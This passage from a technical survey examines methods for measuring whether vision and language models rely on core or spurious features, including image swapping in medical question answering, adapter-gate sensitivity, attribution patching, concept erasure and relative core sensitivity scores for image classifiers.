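In the same study, a small language model trained on questions from a chest X-ray test, without the images, beat much larger vision-language models and radiologists on new questions from that test. This shows that many answers can be predicted from the questions alone, but not that the other models answered them that way. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

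One proposed filter removes every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the image. Applied to 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images, it left 240, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But the filter also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 49% of five-option questions, even with no clues in the text. Every model got the remaining questions wrong without the image, and the wording of some of them suggests a wrong answer. That may explain why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

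How the image is removed also affects the result. GPT-5.1 was usually less accurate when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt did not mention the missing image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added "unknown" as an answer option. One Qwen3 model never chose it when there was no image, but chose it 5% of the time when much of the image was black and 81% of the time when the image was full of noise. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) defines a model as visually reliant if its prediction changes when the image is removed or made uninformative. By that definition, a model that normally answers from the question alone but refuses when it detects a blank image would count as relying on images.

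### Swapping the image

Replacing the image with another real one avoids most refusals and gives the model a familiar kind of input. Gu and colleagues chose 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign that it relies on learned links between images and answers. But the result is also evidence that GPT-5 uses the image. If it had ignored the image and kept its original answers, those that had been correct would now be wrong, and it would have scored at most 16.7%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

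A single swap does not show whether the model reacted to the medical finding or to some other difference between the images. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, therefore used two swaps. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a particular finding, and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In one swap the right answer stayed the same, and in the other it was reversed. They then counted how many of the model's originally correct answers changed:

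| Model | Right answer stays the same | Right answer is reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 points |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 points |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

An ideal model would change none of its answers after the first swap, which keeps the finding the same, and all of them after the second, which changes it. MedGemma and Qwen clearly use the finding, but they keep about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray makes the opposite answer correct. Mistral's answers change about as often whether or not the finding does, so it reacts to the image without using the finding. LLaVA-Med answers "yes" to every question.

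Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced every X-ray with noise or a photograph of a cat. MedGemma and Qwen then answered "no" whenever they answered, so they kept their correct "no" answers and lost all their correct "yes" answers. The replacement would have reduced their accuracy to zero if every patient had had the finding, but it could not have lowered their accuracy if no patient had, and the models would then have seemed not to use the image at all.

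A model's confidence does not reveal which answers depend on the image. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the models that used the X-ray were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the region a radiologist had marked. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), researchers tried to argue a model out of its answers to 60 Italian medical exam questions, with either the real image or a blank one. When they falsely claimed that others agreed on a different answer, the model gave up 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. When they only expressed doubt, it kept its answers slightly more often with the blank image, giving up 51.8% of them compared with 62.5% with the real one.

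## Perturbing components inside the model

Editing an image or a text risks producing an input unlike those the model trained on. Someone with access to the model's internals can leave the input alone and perturb the computation instead. For example, they can keep a photograph of a cow on grass intact and weaken or replace the part of the model that processes the grass. This approach also suits features that have no location in the input, such as the tone of a review. However, they have to find the right part of the model, and the altered internal state may be as unnatural as a blacked-out image.

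### Adapters and gates

Chung and colleagues avoid searching for the right parts by adding their own. Much of a neural network consists of large grids of numbers called weight matrices, which multiply the activations in each layer. Retraining all of them is expensive, so developers often freeze them and train a small addition called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA:

W′ = W + BAᵀ

W is the frozen matrix. B and A are narrow matrices with r columns each, where r is the rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8, the rank FiLoRA uses, contains 65,536.

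FiLoRA trains several adapters side by side, one for each group of evidence, such as the plot of a film or the look of its poster. It multiplies each adapter by a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

W′ = W + sum over groups g of (gate g × B_g A_gᵀ)

A gate of 0 would switch the group's adapter off. A small network sets all the gates based on an instruction, such as one to focus on the plot and ignore the poster's colours. Each gate has the same value in every layer.

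The metric that Chung and colleagues named Reliance Sensitivity, here called gate RS, is

gate RS of group g = average of | d log p(y given x, I) / d gate g |

where x is the input, I is the instruction and y is the correct label. The derivative is the rate at which the log-probability of the correct label changes as the gate begins to move. If gate RS is 0.18, moving the gate by 0.01 changes the probability of the correct label by a factor of about 1.0018 on average. Unlike the general measure, gate RS only calculates what an extremely small perturbation would do.

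### What FiLoRA found

Chung and colleagues tested FiLoRA on three classification datasets. MM-IMDb involves identifying a film's genre from its poster and plot, and CREMA-D and RAVDESS involve identifying the emotion an actor expresses in a recording. The researchers added adapters to two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and to Gemma-3n for the films, and to Qwen2.5-Omni, AV-HuBERT and AudioCLIP for the recordings.

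To make the gates respond to instructions, Chung and colleagues varied the model's training label. When the instruction emphasised core evidence, they used the correct label. When it emphasised spurious evidence, they used a proxy label, predicted by another model that was told to use only cues such as the poster's colours and typography. Agreement between the proxy and correct labels was 0.68 for MM-IMDb, 0.61 for CREMA-D and 0.59 for RAVDESS. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the other model may not have fully ignored the core evidence. An optional term in the training loss also rewarded gates for opening or closing as the instruction implied.

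The main results are:

| Instruction | Core RS | Spurious RS | Core divided by spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on core features | 0.184 | 0.071 | 2.59 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 | 1.14 |
| Ignore core features | 0.069 | 0.153 | 0.45 |

The instructions changed which adapters affected the prediction most. The training rewarded this change, so the first and last rows show that Chung and colleagues can steer the model, but not which features it would use by default. The neutral row is better evidence of the default, and they describe it as comparatively balanced. They do not say which dataset that row comes from, and the results in their appendix differ by dataset. Under neutral instructions, core and spurious RS were 0.11 and 0.16 for MM-IMDb, 0.14 and 0.11 for CREMA-D, and 0.13 and 0.12 for RAVDESS. So the balance depends on the dataset, and the spurious adapters had more effect for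 MM-IMDb, the film dataset. Without error bars, it is hard to know whether the small difference for RAVDESS is meaningful.

Because the formula takes an absolute value, RS does not show the direction of the effect. The model has learned to give the proxy label when instructed to ignore core features, and that label is often wrong. A high spurious RS may therefore mean that the spurious adapters make the correct label less likely.

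Chung and colleagues tried other ways of grouping the adapters. The ratio of core to spurious RS was 2.47 when the groups matched kinds of evidence, 1.53 when they matched parts of the model's architecture, and 1.08 when they were random. The random grouping, which serves as a control, shows that gates alone do not produce a large difference. However, an adapter for "visual appearance" may also process other information, because every adapter in a layer receives the same activations, which can mix information from the poster and the plot. Only training gives each adapter its role.

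In a separate test, the researchers removed spurious features and counted how many predictions stayed the same. More predictions stayed the same with FiLoRA than with full retraining, ordinary adapters or prompting alone. This suggests that FiLoRA can reduce reliance on spurious features. The test does not validate gate RS as a measurement, because it did not compare each group's RS with the effect of removing that group.

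### What gate RS can miss

Gate RS covers only the adapters, although the frozen weights can use the same features. Suppose the log-odds of "horror" (the score z in the cow model) are

z = 4 × dark poster + 0.1 × gate × dark poster

where "dark poster" is 1 or 0 and the gate is 1. For a film with a dark poster, closing the gate lowers the probability of "horror" from 0.984 to 0.982. Replacing the poster with a light one lowers it to 0.5. The gate has almost no effect, yet the prediction depends entirely on the poster.

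Gate RS also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose a gate of 0.8 has an RS of 0.18. If we halve the gate to 0.4 and double the adapter's update, their product stays the same, and so does every prediction. But moving the gate by 0.01 now has twice the effect, so RS doubles to 0.36. Multiplying the gate by the gradient avoids this, since 0.8 × 0.18 and 0.4 × 0.36 are both 0.144.

So a core-to-spurious ratio above 1 does not establish that the core adapters matter more, because rescaling one group could push the ratio below 1. Comparing instructions within one trained model is safer. If we rescaled the core adapters so that core RS doubled under every instruction, the ratios of 2.59 and 0.45 would become 5.18 and 0.90, but the first would still be almost six times the second. Comparing separately trained models is less safe because their adapters may be scaled differently. On MM-IMDb,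 the larger Qwen model had a higher RS than the smaller one for both core features (0.17 against 0.11) and spurious features (0.21 against 0.16), but its training may simply have produced smaller gates and larger updates. The comparison between semantic and random groupings has the same weakness.

Finally, a gradient describes only what happens near the gate's current value. Suppose the log-odds of the correct label are 10 times the gate, and the gate is 1. The probability of that label is then 0.99995, and the derivative of its logarithm is 10 × (1 − 0.99995), or about 0.0005. Judged by gate RS, the group hardly matters, even though closing the gate reduces the log-odds to 0 and the probability to 0.5. The derivative is small because the model is saturated, meaning it is already so confident that a small change in the evidence makes almost no difference.

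One remedy is to close each gate and measure the effect, which takes only one extra run of the model per group. A completely closed gate may be outside the range of values that occurred in training, so another option is to move the gate between the values it takes under opposite instructions. On MM-IMDb, a group's gate value differed between instructions to focus on the group and to ignore it by an average of 0.42 for core groups and 0.47 for spurious ones.

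### Comparing gradients with finite changes

Researchers who study how language models work internally have tested how well gradients predict the effects of larger changes. The standard way to make such a change is activation patching. Researchers run the model on two prompts, such as one about Barcelona and one about Beijing. They then repeat the first run with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second, and record how the output changes. The component might be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. As with a shuffled column in a table, the replacement value is realistic but may not fit the values around it.

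Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) × gradient of the output with respect to the activation

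The formula includes the size of the change, so it avoids gate RS's problem with scale. But it is still a linear approximation, which can make important components look unimportant.

One cause of error in gradient estimates is saturation, which Kramár and colleagues found to be common in attention. Another is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is only 0.1. To reduce these errors, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention step exactly and estimate only the rest of the computation. They also repeat the estimate with the gradient through one layer blocked at a time, which disrupts the cancellation.

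They recommend ranking the components by their estimated effects, then patching the highest-ranked ones to measure their actual effects. This identifies overestimated effects but not important components that were ranked too low, so they also patch random subsets of the rest to bound how large a missed effect could be. They are less confident about gradient estimates for coarse components such as whole layers, where a larger change is more likely to have a nonlinear effect. A FiLoRA gate scales an adapter in every layer at once, so the same concern applies to gate RS.

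Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors on models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each task, they took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that uses the curvature of the output, meaning how quickly the gradient itself changes. The correction can work in one step or split the change into several smaller steps. These are some of the results:

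| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, working out who received something | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, working out who received something | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

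The errors came mainly from how the rest of the network responded to the change, not from the component itself. A correction based only on the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%. The full correction worked well on some tasks but hardly helped with recalling facts, and in one case a single step made the estimate much worse.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, which is the size of the one-step correction divided by the size of the original estimate. They treat an estimate as suspect if its score exceeds 0.3. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by the gradient, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its warning score was 1.32. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

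Closing the saturated gate lowers the log-probability by 0.693, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.0005. The warning score is 5, so the method would correctly flag the estimate. The one-step correction raises the predicted drop only to 0.003, while five steps raise it to 0.53. For a small number of gates, closing each one and measuring the result is simpler and more accurate.

Averaging over many inputs does not necessarily remove the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that gradient estimates for a given component tend to be wrong in the same direction on every prompt of a task. If each estimate is 0.2 too low, the average over a thousand prompts is also 0.2 too low. But consistent errors are easier to correct. They patched components exactly on a few prompts, recorded the average error for each component,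 and added it to the estimates for other prompts. On a task that required recalling facts, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%. A similar correction works within a single prompt, where many components' errors share a sign. In Gemma-2-9B, measuring a sample of neurons and shifting the other estimates by the sample's median error made the estimates 17% to 26% more accurate than using the same computing time to patch only the highest-ranked neurons. A measurer could check gate RS in the same way, by moving the gates on a sample of inputs.

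### Erasing a concept from the activations

Patching changes components, but information about a feature may be spread over many of them. Concept erasure instead tries to remove the information from a whole layer's activations. Elazar and colleagues did this in their BERT experiments with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP repeatedly trains a new probe and removes the directions it uses, stopping when a probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer.

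Each round can also remove other information. Comparing the result with removing random directions shows whether the chosen directions matter, but not whether they contain only the intended concept. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control. After erasing a property, they gave the correct value back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final step. With fine-grained part-of-speech tags, word-prediction accuracy recovered from 12% to 93%, close to the original 94%. With grammatical dependency labels, it recovered from 7% to only 74%, so the erasure must have removed something else. Retraining can also repair unrelated damage, so this control may overstate how much of the lost accuracy was due to the erased property.

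Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can detect a concept if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept, such as noun or verb. Their method erases a concept with the smallest linear edit that makes these averages equal. When they repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 categories, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech. INLP had its largest effect in layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest in layer 11.

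Belrose and colleagues then erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several larger language models. For LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Someone using only the older method would have overestimated the effect by a factor of about 2.5. LEACE, too, may disrupt more than the model's use of parts of speech. It raised the loss of Pythia-12B to 3.20, higher than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use those frequencies.

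Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested the interventions themselves. BERT had to choose a verb for sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the subject is singular but the nearest noun is plural. The researchers either erased the subject's number or switched it from singular to plural or the reverse. They then used separately trained probes to calculate two scores from 0 to 1. Completeness is high if the probe finds the intended result, which is the opposite number after a switch and no preference after an erasure. Selectivity is high if the number of the other noun still looks the same. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

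reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

These are the best results for four of the methods in BERT's final layer:

| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erase | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erase | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | Switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AlterRep | Switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

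AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves the activations to the other side of each probe's boundary. This made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time, as expected if BERT uses the subject's number. However, the comparison may be unfair to erasure. Every English subject in these sentences is either singular or plural, so no real sentence produces an activation without a number, and a probe trained on real sentences may misclassify such an activation. Canby and colleagues consider this a likely explanation for erasure's low completeness scores. This is still a reason to prefer switching, because a switched activation at least corresponds to a sentence someone could write.

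No method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep was the best in the last three of BERT's 12 layers, and nonlinear methods such as FGSM were better in the earlier layers. All these methods depend on a probe to find the concept, and Tiwari and colleagues' experiment showed that a probe can be poor at identifying the directions the model uses. So if an erasure has little effect, it may have removed the wrong directions.

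### Removing sparse features

A sparse autoencoder can find features without researchers choosing the concepts in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to one thing a person can recognise.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features to remove a spurious dependence on gender from a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Their method, SHIFT, first identifies the features that influence the classifier. A person then looks at texts that strongly activate each feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task, and the researchers set the irrelevant features to zero. This removed almost all of the dependence. It worked as well as removing the 55 features that contributed most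 to predicting gender, which the researchers identified using data where gender and profession were not linked. SHIFT does not need such data, but it requires a person to recognise the spurious features.

Later work reduced the need for human judgement. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model to judge the features, and again found that removing the spurious ones made a biased classifier more accurate. Scores with and without the language model's judgements had a correlation of 0.81, so much of the result came from an automatic ranking. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also replaced the human judge with a ranking, and tried removing between 1 and 200 features. But both rankings use information about the spurious attribute, so they can confirm a suspected dependence more easily than discover a new one.

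Removing features one at a time may reveal little. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features one by one in an aircraft image classifier. Some suppressions slightly reduced the evidence for the correct class, but none changed a prediction. The features did mark image regions that mattered to the classifier, so the evidence was probably spread over many features. The measurer should therefore also remove related features together, as SHIFT does. Later layers can also compensate for a missing feature, as discussed in a later section.

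The autoencoder introduces error because it does not rebuild the activations perfectly. If replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.84, and then removing a feature lowers it to 0.82, the feature accounts for only 0.02 of the total 0.08 drop. The aircraft study made this correction. The test also misses any information that the autoencoder fails to capture, much as gate RS leaves out the frozen weights.

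A newer approach keeps only stable components. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) look for circuits, small sets of components that can do a task without the rest of the model. They drop any component that enters or leaves the circuit when the set of example images changes slightly. For digital watches, the neurons that remained responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those dropped responded to hands and wrists. The resulting circuit was 34% smaller and 26% more accurate, and circuits found this way worked better on unfamiliar kinds of images. But a stable component isn't necessarily core. If nearly every photograph of a cow shows grass, a neuron that responds to grass could remain in the circuit however the examples change.

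## Turning output changes into a score

After the perturbation, there are two predictions for every input, one from before the change and one from after. The same predictions can look like a large effect or no effect, depending on what the measurer records and whether increases and decreases can cancel out.

### What to record for each input

Suppose a classifier has two labels, "monitor" and "keyboard", and a measurer blurs the keyboard in four photographs of monitors:

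| Photograph | Probability of "monitor" before | After | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | Right both times |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | Right, then wrong |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | Wrong, then right |
| D | 0.10 | 0.40 | Wrong both times |

Blurring the keyboard moves every probability by 0.30, so the classifier clearly responds to it. Five common measures give very different impressions of the same results:

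| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | 0 |
| Flip rate | 50% |
| Average change in the right label's probability | 0 |
| Average absolute change in that probability | 0.30 |
| Average change in log loss | −0.25 |

Accuracy stays at 50% because the gain on photograph C offsets the loss on photograph B, and the signed changes in probability also cancel out. The flip rate counts B and C but not A and D, where the probability changed just as much but did not cross 0.5. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the right label's probability, so it gives most weight to confident mistakes. It falls by 1.39 for D and rises by only 0.41 for A, so by this measure the classifier improves without the keyboard.

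The absolute change in probability works best in this example, but with more than two labels, it ignores changes among the wrong ones. Blurring might, for instance, move a probability of 0.3 from "keyboard" to "desk" and leave "monitor" at 0.6, which would count as no change. A distance between the full sets of probabilities, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Matton and colleagues used, would detect this shift.

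The absolute change also counts random fluctuation as reliance. If noise raises a probability by 0.1 on half of the draws and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, the average signed change is 0 but the average absolute change is 0.1. Averaging the predictions over many draws before taking the absolute value of the change removes most of this error.

Signed changes also affect the two indices in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. If removing one background token lowers the model's confidence by 0.02 and removing another raises it by 0.02, the two changes cancel out in the average-based index. The maximum-based index uses only the largest drop in confidence from removing a single token, so it excludes background tokens whose removal raises confidence.

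### When corrupting a spurious feature raises accuracy

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) report in *Spuriosity Rankings* that blurring the keyboard and desk in a photograph of a monitor improved the classifier's prediction. Blurring keeps the colours and rough shapes, so they suggest that the keyboard's fine texture had made the prediction worse.

They also looked for this effect in unaltered photographs. For each of the 357 ImageNet classes with a known spurious feature, they ranked the photographs by how strongly that feature appeared, using the neurons identified by Singla and Feizi's method. They defined the spurious gap as accuracy on the ten highest-ranked photographs minus accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. The gap is usually positive because spurious features usually help, but it was negative in 15.7% of the classes.

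The class "car wheel" had a large negative gap, with accuracy 54.2 points lower when the spurious feature, the body of the car, was strong. The body is a core feature for several other classes, so a model tends to label a photograph of a whole car as a type of car. Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features they studied are core for some other class.

In some of the photographs counted as mistakes, the model may have correctly named an object that the label left out. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the photographs with the strongest spurious features contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of those with the weakest.

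A signed average over classes can hide a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose that corrupting the feature lowers accuracy by 20 points in half of the classes and raises it by 20 points in the other half. The average change is zero, even though the model relies on the feature in every class.

Perturbing features can raise even a model's overall accuracy. When Singla and colleagues added noise outside the core regions, the accuracy of EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, rose from 87.2% to 91.2%. Three of the other 41 models also improved slightly. The signed change is worth reporting for each class because it shows whether a feature helps or harms the model, but a flip rate or an absolute change better measures how much the model relies on the feature.

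### Correcting for general robustness

Some models lose little accuracy from noise anywhere in an image. The gap between their core and spurious accuracy is small even if they rely heavily on one region. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), introduced relative foreground sensitivity to correct for this. Singla and colleagues applied the same formula to their core masks and called it relative core sensitivity (RCS):

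RCS = (C − S) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m)), where m = (C + S) / 2

C is core accuracy, measured with noise outside the core regions, and S is spurious accuracy, measured with noise on the core regions. Their average, m, represents the model's general robustness to noise.

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. With m fixed, the gap widens as C rises and S falls by the same amount, until one of them reaches the end of its range from 0 to 1. If m is below 0.5, S reaches 0 first, when C is 2m, so the largest gap is 2m. If m is above 0.5, C reaches 1 first, when S is 2m − 1, so the largest gap is 2(1 − m). Dividing by the largest gap keeps the score between −1 and 1. A positive score means that noise does more damage in the core regions than outside them.

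Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on Salient ImageNet-1M, and it had a core accuracy of 52.02% and a spurious accuracy of 12.12%. The steps are:

1. The average is (52.02 + 12.12) / 2 = 32.07%.
2. The gap is 52.02 − 12.12 = 39.90 points.
3. The average is below 50%, so the largest possible gap is 2 × 32.07 = 64.14 points.
4. The score is 39.90 / 64.14, or about 0.62.

Moayeri and colleagues also define a version for single images, which replaces the two accuracies with the probability the model assigns to the correct label under each kind of noise. This version can show which photographs a model recognises mainly by their backgrounds.

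### Why a high score can mean a fragile model

When the average is below 50%, the formula simplifies to

RCS = (C − S) / (C + S)

so the score depends only on the ratio of the two accuracies. A model with a core accuracy of 5% and a spurious accuracy of 0% gets a perfect score of 1. Yet if that model gets 80% right without noise, corrupting the background alone costs it 75 points. It may rely heavily on the background, or it may simply fail on noisy images.

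When the average is above 50%, the same formula applies to the error rates:

RCS = (errors with core noise − errors with non-core noise) / (sum of the two)

These error rates include mistakes the model makes without any noise. If a model is very robust, most of its errors may be of this kind, and they bring the score closer to zero.

Both problems appear in the results that Singla and colleagues published for their 42 models. The last column of this table, calculated from their figures, divides the accuracy lost to core noise by the accuracy lost to non-core noise:

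| Model | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 | 4.5 |
| ViT-T/16 | 61.1% | 36.8% | 11.7% | 0.52 | 2.0 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 | 3.7 |
| Swin-S | 93.6% | 93.1% | 89.2% | 0.22 | 9.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 | 2.2 |

All but the first are vision transformers. ViT-T/16 lost 24 points when noise covered everything outside the core regions, more than any other model, but it has the fourth-highest RCS of the 42. Swin-S lost only half a point from the same noise and more than nine times as much from core noise, but its RCS is less than half of ResNet-50's. Swin-S got about 6.4% of its answers wrong before any noise was added, and those errors make up most of the denominator of its RCS.

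The ratio of losses is unstable when the losses are small, as with Swin-S, and makes no sense for EfficientNet-B4, whose accuracy rose. Publishing all three accuracies next to the score is safer, because readers can then see whether a difference in RCS comes from the regions or from the model's general performance.

### Two comparisons of image classifiers from 2022

Moayeri and colleagues built the RIVAL10 dataset from about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as ship, bird and truck. Crowdworkers outlined the object in each photograph, so the study compared the whole object with the whole background. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each model for the ten classes, and every model got more than 90% of the untouched test photographs right.

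They then added Gaussian noise to the object or the background at seven levels, with standard deviations from 30/255 to 210/255 (0.12 to 0.82 if pixel values run from 0 to 1). They made ten random draws at each level for each of roughly 5,000 test photographs, or about 350,000 trials per model.

ResNets trained on images altered to mislead them (adversarial training) had much lower relative foreground sensitivity than ordinary ResNets. This was surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easier to mislead. Models trained by contrastive learning, which matches related images or images with their captions, also tended to score lower. Scores also depended heavily on the class of object. Several models were often more sensitive to noise around a ship than to noise on it, and heatmaps highlighted water and coasts.

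On average, the heatmaps overlapped with the object to a similar degree in all the models, including those with very different scores. The heatmaps alone would therefore not have shown the differences between models.

Singla and colleagues tested more models on far more images, about 227,000 from 985 classes, but at only one noise level, 0.25. They did not retrain any part of the models. Convolutional networks averaged an RCS of 0.41 and transformers 0.23. The lowest scores came from transformer versions of CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images and classifies a photograph by comparing it with descriptions of the classes.

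Some of CLIP's disadvantage may come from the test images. Salient ImageNet-1M consists of ImageNet training photographs, which the other models had already learned from, while CLIP classified them without any ImageNet training. This probably helps explain the many errors CLIP made on images without noise, which lower its RCS. But CLIP ViT-B/32 also had one of the lowest ratios of losses, so the extra errors do not explain the whole difference.

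Adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The published results for individual networks show that this decrease came entirely from the stronger of two levels of training. Networks with the stronger training scored 0.31, while those with the milder training scored slightly higher than ordinary ResNets. In RIVAL10, the strength of adversarial training made little difference.

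The stronger training also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy without noise from 92% to 82%, and the additional errors reduce its RCS. But its ratio of losses rose from 4.5 to 5.1, while ResNet-18's fell from 5.5 to 4.1. The RIVAL10 result is stronger evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, because all the models in that study were highly accurate without noise.

### Why the verdict on transformers depends on the noise level

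In RIVAL10, transformers sometimes scored lower than ResNets when the noise was weak. As the noise grew stronger, the transformers' scores rose while the ResNets' stayed mostly stable. The Salient ImageNet-1M comparison used a single noise level, 0.25, which lies between the second and third of RIVAL10's seven levels. It therefore tested transformers in the range where their RIVAL10 scores were lowest.

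Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers adapt by paying less attention to the background when an image is badly corrupted. But the formula could produce part of the rise even if the model did not adapt at all. Suppose a transformer gets 5% of photographs wrong without noise, and that noise on the object always causes four times as many additional errors as noise on the background:

| Noise | Errors with background noise | Errors with object noise | Score |
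|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 + 1 = 6% | 5 + 4 = 9% | 3/15 = 0.20 |
| Strong | 5 + 8 = 13% | 5 + 32 = 37% | 24/50 = 0.48 |

The score more than doubles because the original errors become a smaller part of the total. The change would be smaller for a ResNet because even weak noise causes enough new errors to outweigh the original ones.

A different perturbation supports the view that transformers cope well without backgrounds. When Moayeri and colleagues replaced the background with plain grey, transformers stayed accurate, while adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR, a contrastive model, lost the most accuracy. When the researchers retrained each model's last layer on the grey-background images, only the transformers' features were good enough for high accuracy. However, Jain, Salman and colleagues found that convolutional networks react more strongly than transformers to blank regions,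 so the grey itself may cause some of this difference.

The kind of training can matter as much as the architecture. Singla and colleagues found that self-supervised training, which begins with unlabelled images, raised the average RCS of transformers by 0.10 and lowered that of ResNets by 0.15. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, which uses a newer test that drops tokens, also found that the training method substantially affects how much models rely on spurious features, even when they have the same architecture.

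Both 2022 studies suggest that heavy data augmentation (training on cropped or otherwise altered copies of each image) may also have made some transformers more sensitive to backgrounds, perhaps by damaging the core regions during training. Neither study tested this directly.

### Comparing models on unaltered photographs

Wang and colleagues, some of whom worked on the two earlier comparisons, give three objections to scores that use noise. Noisy images differ from the images a model normally processes. The scores vary too much with the strength and type of noise. Models also differ in how well they tolerate noise, partly because some were trained on noisy images, so comparing their losses is unfair.

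Wang and colleagues measured their spurious gap, which uses no noise, for 89 models. Every model was 10 to 30 points less accurate when the spurious features were weak or absent. The gap's variance was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. Models tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data affects a model's reliance on spurious features far more than the training method does.

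That conclusion is plausible, but the small number of photographs makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Each class's gap depends on only ten photographs at each end of the ranking. If every model misclassifies one of them because it is blurry or wrongly labelled, the class's gap shifts by 10 points for all 89 models. This increases both the variation between classes and the correlation between models.

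More accurate models tend to do better on both sets of photographs, so the researchers also compared each model with the general trend. They fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the photographs with weak spurious features from accuracy on those with strong ones. A model that gets 65% when the line predicts 60% has an "effective robustness" of 5 points. CLIP scored highest when it classified images without any ImageNet training, and adversarially trained ResNets scored lowest.

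The result for adversarial training agrees with both noise studies, but the one for CLIP contradicts its very low RCS. One explanation is that CLIP learned from a larger and more varied set of images, in which ImageNet's spurious correlations may be weaker. CLIP could then do well on unusual but real photographs and still react badly to background noise, in which case its low RCS would partly measure that reaction.

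Unlike a perturbation test, the spurious gap cannot show which difference between images caused the errors. Photos of otters on land and in water differ in background, but they may also differ in pose, lighting and distance from the camera. Beery and colleagues' comparison of camera sites has the same weakness.

### Training a model to improve its score

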